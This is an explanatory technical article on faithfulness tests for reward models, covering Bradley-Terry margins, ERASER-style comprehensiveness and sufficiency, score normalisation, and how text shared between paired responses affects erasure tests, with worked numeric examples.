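# Faithfulness tests for reward models: do they actually use their input context?

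## What a reward model reads and what its score should depend on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that measures how good the response is for that prompt. It is usually written r(x, y), where x is the context and y is the response. The context includes the question and any earlier turns of the conversation, standing instructions, documents or images. In most cases, it is just the text prompt that comes before the response.

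Developers use these numbers where asking a person every time would be impractical. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts or to choose examples for a training set.

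All of this assumes that the score measures how well the response fits the prompt, but the network may not have learned to measure that. A model that gives high scores to fluent, confident, well-organised text will look competent much of the time, even if the question has no effect on the score.

### From text to a number

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its input has the same format. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how a short script called a chat template turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that the model processes), with special markers to show where each message begins and whose it is. The system message contains standing instructions, the user message contains the question, and the assistant message contains the answer. In Lambert's example, the system message is an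 instruction to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A sensible answer in plain English would be a fault because it ignores the system message, which the user may never see.

To score a response, the software places it after the rest of the input, as the last assistant turn. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of reward models as filters for training data, formatted inputs this way for most of the models it compared, using each model's own template. It truncated inputs to 4,096 tokens from the right, so a very long input kept the start of the prompt but lost the end of the response. Such details affect what a score can depend on, because a model cannot use text that the software removed.

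The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. In a left-to-right model, each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prompt's vectors therefore contain nothing about the response, and only the last token's vector can depend on all of both. An ordinary language model uses that last vector to predict the next token. A reward model instead has a scalar head, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the products. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes this as r = φᵀe(x, y), where e(x, y) is the last vector and φ is the vector of weights.

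This design does not guarantee that the score depends on the prompt. The prompt can affect the score only by changing the final vector in a way that changes its weighted sum, and whether that happens depends on training.

By default, a reward model scores one response per pass. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which deals with models that also take images and video, proposes feeding in all the candidate responses at once, with separators between them. A response's score can then depend on the other candidates as well as on the prompt, which would complicate any faithfulness test.

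### Preference pairs and the margin

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt, and a rater marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Raters find this easier than scoring each response. Someone may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still pick the more accurate of two without hesitation, to use an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT project ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

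Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The margin is the difference between their scores under the same prompt:

m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, passes the margin through the logistic function σ to get the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

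Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss, −log σ(m), small on average over the pairs.

Suppose a model scores the chosen response at 2.0 and the rejected one at 0.5. The margin is 1.5, the probability is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −1.5, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same results as 2.0 and 0.5 because only the difference enters the formula. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt therefore doesn't change the loss.

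The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is −(1 − σ(m)). A pair's gradient is therefore scaled by 0.5 at margin 0, by 0.18 at margin 1.5, and by less than 0.02 at margin 4. Once some feature of the response text has produced a wide margin, the model learns almost nothing more from the pair, including about how the response fits the prompt.

### Ratings, steps and verdicts

Some developers train on absolute ratings. In HelpSteer, a public dataset, annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and a model can learn from such ratings by minimizing the squared difference between its score and the rating. The architecture can stay the same, but ratings fix the level of the scores as well as their order. A model that outputs 12.0 and 10.5 where annotators gave 3 and 2 incurs a large loss, even though it ranks the responses correctly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list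 Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward among the models whose training combined both losses.

In mathematics, the rating can be a simple label of right or wrong. An outcome reward model learns from such labels to predict whether a solution ends in the correct answer. Lambert cautions that a model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution is still a Bradley-Terry model, even though some papers call it an outcome model.

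A process reward model is trained on worked solutions whose steps are labelled correct, neutral or incorrect, and it gives a score at the end of each step. A single score for the whole solution has to be derived from these, for example by taking the mean or the lowest, and any finding about that score depends partly on the method chosen. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the score of the final step.

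A generative judge is a language model instructed to compare answers, and it has no scalar head. In the setup of *Generative Reward Models* (2024), its input contains the conversation and both answers, and it writes a short comparison and names a winner. Wu's survey of the field, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), calls this pairwise scoring, as opposed to pointwise scoring, which rates one response by itself. Judges can also score pointwise, but the scores are coarse. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten sampled digits per response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, 27 and 36 percent of the pairs under one prompt still tied. A judge's instructions usually tell it to consider the user's question. A scalar model gets no such instruction, but the judge may not follow it.

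*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes one more family, language models tuned with direct preference optimisation. This method tunes a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the tuned model can then supply an implicit reward.

### Three things called "faithful"

Researchers use the word *faithful* for three different properties, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

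An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed. If a tool highlights five words as the reason for a score, the explanation is faithful when those words did cause the score, even if they seem like poor reasons. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, can be faithful or unfaithful in the same sense.

A response is faithful if its source document supports what it says. A summary that adds a casualty figure missing from the news article is unfaithful in this sense, and a reader can see that without looking inside a model.

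A score is faithful if it depends on the input it ought to depend on. Most tools for testing this come from work on explanations, especially the practice of erasing part of an input to see how much the output changes. However, measures of dependence can also respond to other things. *CRoS* (2026) tested several existing measures of whether an answer depends on the chain of thought by inserting a single answer-revealing sentence at different positions. The measures varied substantially with the position, although the original reasoning steps stayed the same.

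The two senses of faithfulness are connected in practice, because a reward model whose score is unfaithful to its input can lead a language model to write unfaithful text. Suppose a reward model's scores for summaries hardly depend on the article. It will give fluent summaries high scores, and training a language model on those scores will do little to keep its summaries faithful to the article.

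### What the score should depend on

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow". "Blue" and "Red" are both right answers, so a good reward model should score them about equally. Adding "Answer without the letter u", a type of instruction the benchmark also contains, would make "Blue" wrong, while asking instead for a four-letter word would make "Red" wrong. The responses are the same in all three cases, so which one should score higher, if either, depends on the prompt.

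The score should change when an edit to the prompt changes what counts as a good response, and stay the same when the edit is only a typo or a rewording. For problems with a checkable answer, Xu and colleagues write the ideal score as the probability that y is correct given x. Open-ended requests have no such formula. Their responses are also judged on qualities that matter under almost any prompt, such as readability and the absence of abuse, so part of the score can reasonably depend on the response alone. This becomes a problem when that part decides comparisons that should depend on the prompt.

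### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

A reward model is prompt-blind if its ranking of responses does not depend on the prompt. Such a model ranks "Red" and "Blue" in the same order under both instructions, so it gets one pair right and the other wrong. On a benchmark made up only of such reversals, its accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher) would be 50 percent.

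Few benchmarks look like that. In many ordinary pairs, the rejected response breaks off halfway or contradicts itself, so the chosen one would be better under nearly any prompt. A model that ignores the prompt gets these pairs right. If they make up 80 percent of the benchmark and the model scores at chance on the rest, its accuracy is 90 percent.

Training can produce such a model. A preference label records which response won but not which quality decided it, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of Bradley-Terry training. The model has to infer what matters from whatever patterns recur across the data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses a public preference dataset from Skywork, describes a reward model that learns to exploit surface cues. Because those cues predict the chosen response in that data, relying on them lowers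 the training loss.

Comparing a reward model's accuracy with how often human labellers agree doesn't show how much of that accuracy came from the prompt. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and the project's reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6 percent accuracy, which looks close to the best one could hope for.

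Harder benchmarks narrow the gap somewhat. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and in most of its domains the model must find the one correct response among four, so guessing yields 25 percent. Its Focus domain seems well suited to testing whether a model uses the prompt, because a language model slightly rewrites the prompt to produce three responses that miss the original question. The top model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4 percent on Focus, compared with 66.3 percent on precise instructions such as "without the letter u". The Focus score may well show that the model uses the prompt, but accuracy alone cannot rule out another explanation. The correct response is an ordinary completion and the three wrong ones come from a different procedure, so if that procedure leaves any trace in the text, a model could identify the correct response without reading the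 prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model used as a judge, scored only 80.5 percent on Focus, though judges take their input in another form, which makes the comparison weak evidence. The explanation is plausible because Xu and colleagues found that a reward model's ranking of mathematical solutions stayed fairly stable after they removed the question.

Accuracy also discards the size of the margin. Zang and colleagues criticize static benchmarks in general for this, because a model can rank the right response first with dangerously little confidence. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.52 and a margin of 4 to 0.98, but both count as one correct pair. A model could therefore lose nearly all of its margin when the prompt is removed and still have the same accuracy.

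## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, step by step

The most direct way to test whether a model uses part of its input is to remove that part and measure how much the output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into two formulas, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are now the usual starting point for erasure tests on text.

The formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency were written for classifiers, models that choose among fixed labels such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right label, called rationales. A classifier can also have its own rationales, the words that the model or a separate explanation method highlights as the reason for the output. These highlights can closely match the human marks yet have no connection with how the classifier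 reached its answer. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test for that connection.

### Two ways to erase

Let z be the whole input, R the rationale, and p(z) the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label. Then:

comprehensiveness of R = p(z) − p(z without R)

sufficiency of R = p(z) − p(R alone)

Both formulas measure the change in the classifier's confidence in the label it predicted for the full input, even if another label scores higher after the erasure. If the classifier relied on R, removing R should lower that confidence, so high comprehensiveness is good. If R was enough by itself, keeping only R should hardly lower it, so low sufficiency is good.

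Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, use the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as an example. Their classifier gives it a probability of 0.7 for "positive". Without the highlighted words (the rationale), this drops to 0.4, so the comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone got 0.65, the sufficiency would be 0.05, and the rationale would do well on both tests. If they got 0.8, the sufficiency would be −0.1, because the classifier would be more confident with less text. For this review, both scores must be between −0.3 and 0.7, since a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

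In ERASER, a low sufficiency score means that the rationale was sufficient, which causes some confusion. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign for this reason, and *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) subtracts the fall from 1. A high score in either paper therefore corresponds to a low score in ERASER.

A rationale can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment that contains two personal attacks, of which the annotator highlighted one. The classifier made the same prediction from that attack alone. Deleting it changed the probability by only 0.001, because the other attack was still there.

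The two tests can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four input features and a score of 20 when all four are present. A rationale made of features 2 and 3 has a sufficiency of 13 and a comprehensiveness of 15, while one made of features 3 and 4 has values of 14 and 19. Features 2 and 3 are therefore better on sufficiency, where lower is better, but worse on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to the explanation itself, because a reader can't tell from highlighted words alone whether they are meant as words the model needed or words that were enough.

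### Averaging over growing erasures

Many explanation methods score every token by importance, so the tester has to decide how many of the top tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues set the cut-off at the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that this is hard to apply where no human rationales exist, and that different cut-offs make scores incomparable across datasets.

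ERASER's averaged version avoids a single cut-off. The tester ranks the tokens by importance, erases the top 1 percent, and records the fall in probability. The same step follows for the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, each time starting from the full input. The average of the falls is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC comprehensiveness = (1/6) Σ [p(z) − p(z without Rₖ)], for k = 0 to 5

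Here R₁ to R₅ are the five increasingly large sets of tokens. R₀ is empty, so it adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the average. For sufficiency, the tester keeps each set and erases all other tokens.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a version that erases one feature at a time until none remain. For example, suppose a model adds up contributions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 from four words. Erasing the words from most to least important lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, so the average comprehensiveness is 0.75. Erasing them in the opposite order gives total falls of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, so the average sufficiency is 0.50.

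A second model has contributions of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Its comprehensiveness is 0.90 and its sufficiency is 0.35, both better than the first model's. The importance numbers are exactly right for both models, so the second gets better scores only because it relies on fewer words.

Edin and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. On one set of short reviews, the highest AOPC that any word ordering could reach was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They rescale each score so that the worst possible ordering gets 0 and the best gets 1. Checking every ordering is feasible only for very short texts, so they search for approximate limits for longer ones. Rescaling often changed which classifier seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explanation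 methods within one classifier.

An easier safeguard is to compare the explanation's scores with those of a random ordering, as DeYoung and colleagues did. On film reviews, the explanation method LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. Random orderings got 0.058 and 0.330. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that the classifier answered badly, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.028 and the random ordering's was 0.000. A score of 0.028 looks negligible with or without the random baseline, but nobody could tell whether 0.058 on film reviews was a success without it.

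### From a classifier to a reward model

For a reward model, the full input z is the prompt x together with the response y, and the score r(x, y) can take the place of the probability. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) replaces a single token of the response with the padding token, a filler from the model's vocabulary, and records the drop in reward. This drop is in effect the comprehensiveness of a one-token rationale. The method then uses these drops as weights to divide the reward among the tokens.

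The sign needs more careful interpretation than in ERASER. Evidence for a classifier's predicted label should raise that label's probability, so in ERASER a negative value counts against the rationale. A reward model has no predicted label, and its score may be low for a good reason. If a helpful answer that ends with an insult scores −2, and scores 1 without the insult, then the comprehensiveness of the insult is −3, even though the insult is the correct explanation of the low score.

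A larger choice is how to select the rationale. The tester can use an attribution method, which assigns importance to tokens, or fix a segment in advance, such as the whole prompt. The two options use the same formulas but test different things.

When an attribution method picks the tokens, the test evaluates the explanation. Low comprehensiveness suggests that the method picked the wrong tokens or that other tokens carry the same information, not that the reward model is bad. A reward model that doesn't use the prompt at all can have excellent explanations if they highlight the features of the response that it does use. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a related check to natural-language explanations by adding or removing the supposed reason and testing whether the reward changes as predicted.

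When the tester fixes the segment, there is no explanation to blame, and a low comprehensiveness for the prompt is a finding about the model. The score for this response barely depended on the prompt. That may be a fault, but there are at least three innocent possibilities to rule out:

- The response may repeat the information. An answer that begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gives away the question, so the model can still judge it after the question has gone.
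- The comparison may not need the prompt, as when the rejected response breaks off halfway.
- The tester may have erased the wrong segment. If the decisive instruction is in the system message, erasing only the user's question can leave the score nearly unchanged.

Carton and colleagues found similar cases when they applied both tests to human-marked rationales. In one, the text describes a man who "sits" on a couch, and the claim to check describes him "laying" down on it. The annotator highlighted those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. With only these words as input, the classifier's probability for its original label fell by 0.998. Carton and colleagues attributed the drop to the classifier, which had not learned the annotator's rule. In another case, the rationale was at fault because the annotator left out the title of the album that the claim was about.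 A poor result for a human-chosen segment can therefore come from the model or from the person's choice of segment.

High comprehensiveness values also need interpretation, because removing the prompt makes the input unlike those in training, and that alone may change the score.

### Score, margin, probability or ranking

ERASER measures changes in a probability, but the same subtraction works with other numeric outputs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes both tests among its measures for evaluating explanations of how likely a language model finds a fixed response to a prompt. A reward model has four natural outputs to choose from, and the same erasure can produce a large change in one and no change in another.

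The raw score is the simplest output to test. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 2.0 and 0.5 with the prompt, and −1.0 and −2.5 without it. The comprehensiveness of the prompt is then 3.0 for each response. The prompt adds the same amount to both scores, and this prompt offset affects neither the ranking nor the Bradley-Terry loss, even though 3.0 looks like heavy reliance.

The margin removes the offset. If m(x) is the margin under the prompt and m(∅) is the margin after erasing it, the comprehensiveness of the prompt is m(x) − m(∅). In the example, both margins are 1.5, so the comprehensiveness is zero. Studies of explanations also use margins. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, tracks the difference between the two scores of a preference pair across layers. *GrAInS* (2025) erases the most important tokens from a language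 model's input and measures the difference between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred response. For tokens inside the responses, using the margin is more complicated when both responses contain the erased text.

The direction of subtraction also matters. Subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's follows the human label, so a fall in the margin means that the erasure reduced the model's agreement with the rater. To explain the model's own ranking, as ERASER does for a classifier's predicted label, one would subtract the score of the response that the model ranked lower. The two margins have opposite signs on every pair that the model gets wrong.

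The mean change in margin can hide the prompt's effect. If erasing the prompt lowers the margin by 2 on half the pairs and raises it by 2 on the other half, the mean change is zero, although the prompt mattered every time. The mean absolute change, which ignores the sign, would be 2. Shanklin and colleagues' comparison of eight faithfulness measures includes two that use absolute changes. Reporting both means makes sense because the signed mean shows whether the prompt helped and the absolute mean shows whether it had any effect.

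The Bradley-Terry probability σ(m) is easy to interpret and stays between 0 and 1, as in ERASER. The trouble is that the logistic function flattens. Its slope is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and about 0.002 at a margin of 6. The same fall in margin therefore produces very different falls in probability:

| Margin before erasure | Margin after erasure | Fall in margin | Fall in probability |
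|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.004 |

If a model's margin fell from 8 to 4, its probability would fall by less than 0.02. On a benchmark with many easy pairs, the average change in probability would make such a model look almost independent of the prompt. A model with small margins will show larger changes in probability for the same change in margin, because the curve is steeper there.

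Ranking matters most when developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses, which *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) calls best-of-N decoding. Suppose four responses score 3.1, 2.9, 0.4 and −1.0 with the prompt, and 2.6, 2.7, 0.1 and −1.3 without it. No score changes by more than half a point, but the second response now scores highest instead of the first. A tester can count how often the top-scoring response changes, or compare the whole order with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. Here five of the six pairs keep their order, so the correlation is 0.67.

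Rankings don't depend on the scale of the scores, so they are easy to compare between models. But they miss any change in margin that is too small to change a ranking. If removing the prompt halves every margin, no ranking changes, and the model would count as ignoring its prompt. The margin is usually the best main measure of whether a model uses its prompt, reported with the number of changed rankings to show how often the change in margin was large enough to affect the ranking.

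### Putting models on one scale

Falls in margin are comparable between models only if a unit of reward means the same thing in each. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten leaves its rankings and accuracy unchanged but makes every fall ten times larger. Bradley-Terry training gives the unit a meaning in principle, since the margin is supposed to be the log-odds of a rater's preference, but an overconfident model will still have margins that are too wide. A model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 uses a different unit.

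One simple correction is to divide the average fall by the model's average absolute margin on the same pairs with their full prompts. Suppose erasing the prompt lowers the margin by 0.6 on average in model A and by 2.4 in model B, and their average absolute margins are 1.5 and 12. The standardised falls are then 0.4 and 0.2, so model A relies on the prompt more, even though its raw fall is a quarter of model B's. For raw scores, it is better to divide by the spread among responses to the same prompt. The spread across all prompts includes the offsets, which can be large but don't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

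Carton and colleagues standardise each example separately. They divide a rationale's comprehensiveness by the fall in output when the model gets an empty input, which they call the null difference. They do this because a classifier may favour one label by default. The comment classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty input, so an empty rationale looked nearly sufficient for that label.

For a margin, the empty input contains neither response, so the two scores are equal and the null difference is the whole margin. The normalised comprehensiveness of the prompt is then the fraction of the margin lost:

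(m(x) − m(∅)) / m(x)

A margin that falls from 1.5 to 0.3 has lost 80 percent. This fraction is easy to read, but it can become extreme when the original margin is close to zero. For example, a change from 0.05 to −0.40 is a loss of 900 percent. Carton and colleagues limit their values to the range from 0 to 1, which would cap this loss at 100 percent but would also hide every case where erasing the prompt made the margin grow. Dividing the average loss by the average original margin avoids both problems.

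Neither correction solves the problem Edin and colleagues found, since all their classifiers already reported probabilities on the same scale. The classifiers had different limits because they used different numbers of words and combined them differently. Comparing token-level explanations across reward models would also require a rescaling like theirs. Erasing a whole prompt doesn't require ordering its tokens, so the main concern there is the choice of unit.

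### Why two segments give only two numbers

With a prompt and a response, it seems that one could report four results, the comprehensiveness and the sufficiency of each. Two of them are copies. Let f be whichever output the tester measures, let S be a segment of the input z, and let Sᶜ be everything outside S. Write E(z, S) for the input after erasing S. The definitions become:

comp(S) = f(z) − f(E(z, S))

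suff(S) = f(z) − f(E(z, Sᶜ))

Keeping only S is the same operation as erasing Sᶜ. The right-hand side of the formula for suff(S) is therefore the comprehensiveness of Sᶜ:

suff(S) = comp(Sᶜ)

In the four-feature model of Shanklin and colleagues, features 3 and 4 have a sufficiency of 14 and a comprehensiveness of 19, while features 1 and 2 have a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14.

Suppose a reward model scores a prompt with its response at 2.0, the response alone at 1.6, and the prompt alone at −3.0. The comprehensiveness of the prompt and the sufficiency of the response are both 0.4. The comprehensiveness of the response and the sufficiency of the prompt are both 5.0. "The prompt was hardly needed" and "the response was nearly enough" are therefore two descriptions of the same measurement.

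The identity holds only if both tests use the same erasure. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) makes this explicit by defining both measures with one replacement function. With a chat template, the condition is easy to break by accident. A tester might measure comprehensiveness by leaving the user's turn empty, and sufficiency by removing the turn together with its markers. The two results could then differ purely because of the formatting.

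The identity doesn't hold for ERASER's averaged scores either, because the erased sets have different sizes. Comprehensiveness erases 1 to 50 percent of the tokens, while sufficiency keeps those tokens and erases the other 50 to 99 percent. Edin and colleagues use a version that runs through every token, in which sufficiency is exactly the comprehensiveness of the reversed order.

Splitting the input into more than two segments produces new information. With a system message, a question and a response, there are six ways to erase some but not all of the segments, and each gives a separate number. In general, k segments allow 2ᵏ − 2 such erasures, so two segments allow only two.

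When the test measures the margin between two responses' scores, erasing both responses leaves the same prompt twice, so the scores are equal and the margin is zero. The comprehensiveness of the responses is then the entire original margin, whether the model uses the prompt or ignores it. Only erasing the prompt can distinguish these two cases. If the tester replaces the responses with padding instead of deleting them, responses of different lengths may leave a small margin, but that would measure the effect of the padding.

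## What happens when the two responses share most of their text

A reward model scores two inputs for each preference pair. Both contain the prompt, and the responses can share most of their words as well. Shared text can raise or lower both scores together without changing which is higher, so an erasure test can show a large effect on the scores even when the erased text doesn't affect which response the model prefers.

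### Where the overlap comes from

In many datasets the prompt is longer than the response. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, compared the two lengths in six public datasets while developing a way to process each pair's prompt once instead of twice. The last column below is calculated from their ratios.

| Dataset | Prompt length divided by response length (median) | Prompt's share of one input |
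|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 11.14 | 92% |
| Tulu-HelpSteer (single-turn chat) | 6.34 | 86% |
| MetaMath-DPO (mathematics) | 3.91 | 80% |
| HH-RLHF (multi-turn chat) | 2.15 | 68% |
| Capybara (multi-turn chat) | 1.59 | 61% |
| UltraFeedback (single-turn chat) | 0.42 | 30% |

HH-RLHF is a set of paired conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. The two conversations in each pair are identical until the last assistant reply. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) therefore treats everything before that reply as the prompt and only the reply as the response. The prompt then includes the earlier assistant replies, without which a last user message such as "Can you make that shorter?" would mean little.

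The two responses also overlap, and how much depends on how they were produced. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and measured the Jaccard similarity of each pair, which is the number of tokens found in both responses divided by the number found in either. The average similarity was 18 percent when different models wrote the two responses, 39 percent when both came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 43 percent when GPT-4 Turbo minimally revised one response to produce the other.

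Sampling twice from one model therefore produced nearly as much overlap as deliberate editing. This overlap matters not only for benchmarks but also for reinforcement learning, which usually compares several responses from the same model.

Other datasets contain much closer pairs. *VaPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to insert one error into correct answers about images while keeping their length and style. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" became "There are six planes visible in the image". The two responses differed by six word edits on average, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier datasets of the same kind.

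Dataset builders want close pairs, in which the two responses share most of their text, because a preference label doesn't record which difference decided the preference. If only one word differs, length and formatting can't explain the choice. Close pairs are useful for faithfulness tests for the same reason.

Pairs of responses that share most of their text are hard for reward models to rank. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests sensitivity to subtle changes by using GPT-4o to write both responses and introducing small errors into the rejected one. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four scalar reward models scored between 56 and 68 percent on RM-Bench's chat questions, where guessing yields 50. The same models scored between 91 and 99 percent on the ordinary chat questions of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. These are older models. RM-Bench also varies the style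 of its responses, so subtle errors may not account for the whole difference. Still, a tester who applies erasure to close pairs should expect many small margins and many wrong rankings before erasing anything.

### Splitting the score into three parts

Let s be the text that both inputs share, and let d⁺ and d⁻ be the text found only in the chosen and only in the rejected input. The two scores are then r(s, d⁺) and r(s, d⁻). With ∅ standing for erased text, any such score can be written as a sum of three parts:

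r(s, d) = A(s) + B(d) + I(s, d)

A(s) = r(s, ∅)

B(d) = r(∅, d) − r(∅, ∅)

I(s, d) = r(s, d) − r(s, ∅) − r(∅, d) + r(∅, ∅)

A is the score of the shared text by itself. B is what the differing text adds to the score of an empty input. I is the interaction, the remainder that neither text produces alone. Substituting the last three lines into the first gives r(s, d) on both sides, so the split holds for every reward model.

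As an example of an interaction, take the question "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and these two answers:

- "Boil the egg for six minutes, then cool it in cold water."
- "Boil the egg for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water."

The two responses share eleven of their twelve words and differ only in "six" versus "ten". "Six" is better only because of the question, so a model can reflect this only through the interaction between the question and the response.

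Subtracting the rejected score from the chosen one gives the margin:

m(s) = [B(d⁺) − B(d⁻)] + [I(s, d⁺) − I(s, d⁻)]

A(s) has disappeared because it was the same in both scores. If the tester now erases the shared text, the interaction becomes zero by definition, and the margin is just B(d⁺) − B(d⁻). The comprehensiveness of the shared text, measured on the margin, is therefore:

m(s) − m(∅) = I(s, d⁺) − I(s, d⁻)

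So erasing shared text can change the margin only through the interaction. The same derivation works when s is part of the shared text, such as the prompt, and d is everything else. It also holds however the tester erases text, although deletion and padding will generally give different values for the three parts.

The interaction also has to differ between the two responses. Suppose the question is about boiling eggs, and the model adds 1.5 points to any answer on that topic. The model is using the prompt, because the bonus depends on both the question and the answer. But if both answers are about boiling eggs, both get the 1.5 points, which cancel in the difference between their scores. A low comprehensiveness for the prompt on this pair would show only that the prompt didn't help the model choose between these two answers, even though an answer about frying fish might have scored much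 lower.

### Two cases with invented numbers

Suppose a model scores the chosen response at 4.0 and the rejected one at 3.2, and erasing the prompt lowers these scores to 1.5 and 0.9. The margin falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, and the Bradley-Terry probability from 0.69 to 0.65, even though both scores fall by more than 2 points, which on its own would suggest heavy reliance on the prompt.

To complete the split, suppose also that the prompt with no response scores 2.5 and an empty input scores 0.2. The parts are then:

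| Part | Chosen | Rejected | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone, A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Response alone, B | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Interaction, I | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Score | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Erasing the prompt lowers A from 2.5 to 0.2, which takes 2.3 points off each score. The chosen response loses another 0.2 because the interaction is gone. Three quarters of the margin came from the responses alone.

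Suppose a model given the question about the egg scores the six-minute answer at 4.0 and the ten-minute answer at 3.2. Without the question, the scores are 3.3 and 3.9, perhaps because recipes for hard-boiled eggs are more common. The average score is 3.6 either way, so a tester who averaged the drops in raw score would report no effect. But the margin has gone from 0.8 to −0.6, so the model now scores the wrong answer higher. Its probability for the six-minute answer has dropped from 0.69 to 0.35.

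Averaging the absolute changes in raw score doesn't fix the problem. The average is 2.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the first model would still seem to rely on the prompt more. But the margin changes by 0.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so by that measure the second model relies on it more.

### Pairwise training leaves the offset free

Ordinary training can easily produce a model like the one in the first case, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on margins. Adding 10 points to a model's score whenever the input contains a prompt would not change that loss, but erasing the prompt would then lower every score by an extra 10 points. Two models that agree on every preference can therefore have very different comprehensiveness scores for the prompt if the tester measures them on the raw score.

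Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prove this for any amount that is the same for every response to a prompt, whether the model computes it from the prompt alone or from something the responses share. Their result therefore covers the 1.5 points that both egg answers got for being on topic.

Training a reward model on absolute ratings constrains the offset, which makes a fall in its raw score easier to interpret. But the fall still doesn't directly show which of two responses the model prefers.

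Whether the offset matters depends on how developers use the scores. It makes no difference when they pick the best of several responses to one prompt, or when they train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Chen and colleagues use. GRPO samples several outputs for one prompt and subtracts their average reward from each output's reward. But if developers use the scores to filter a dataset with many prompts, a higher offset can move all of a prompt's responses into the selected set. A large fall in raw score matters for that use, and a test based only on margins would miss it.

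### Deleting every difference

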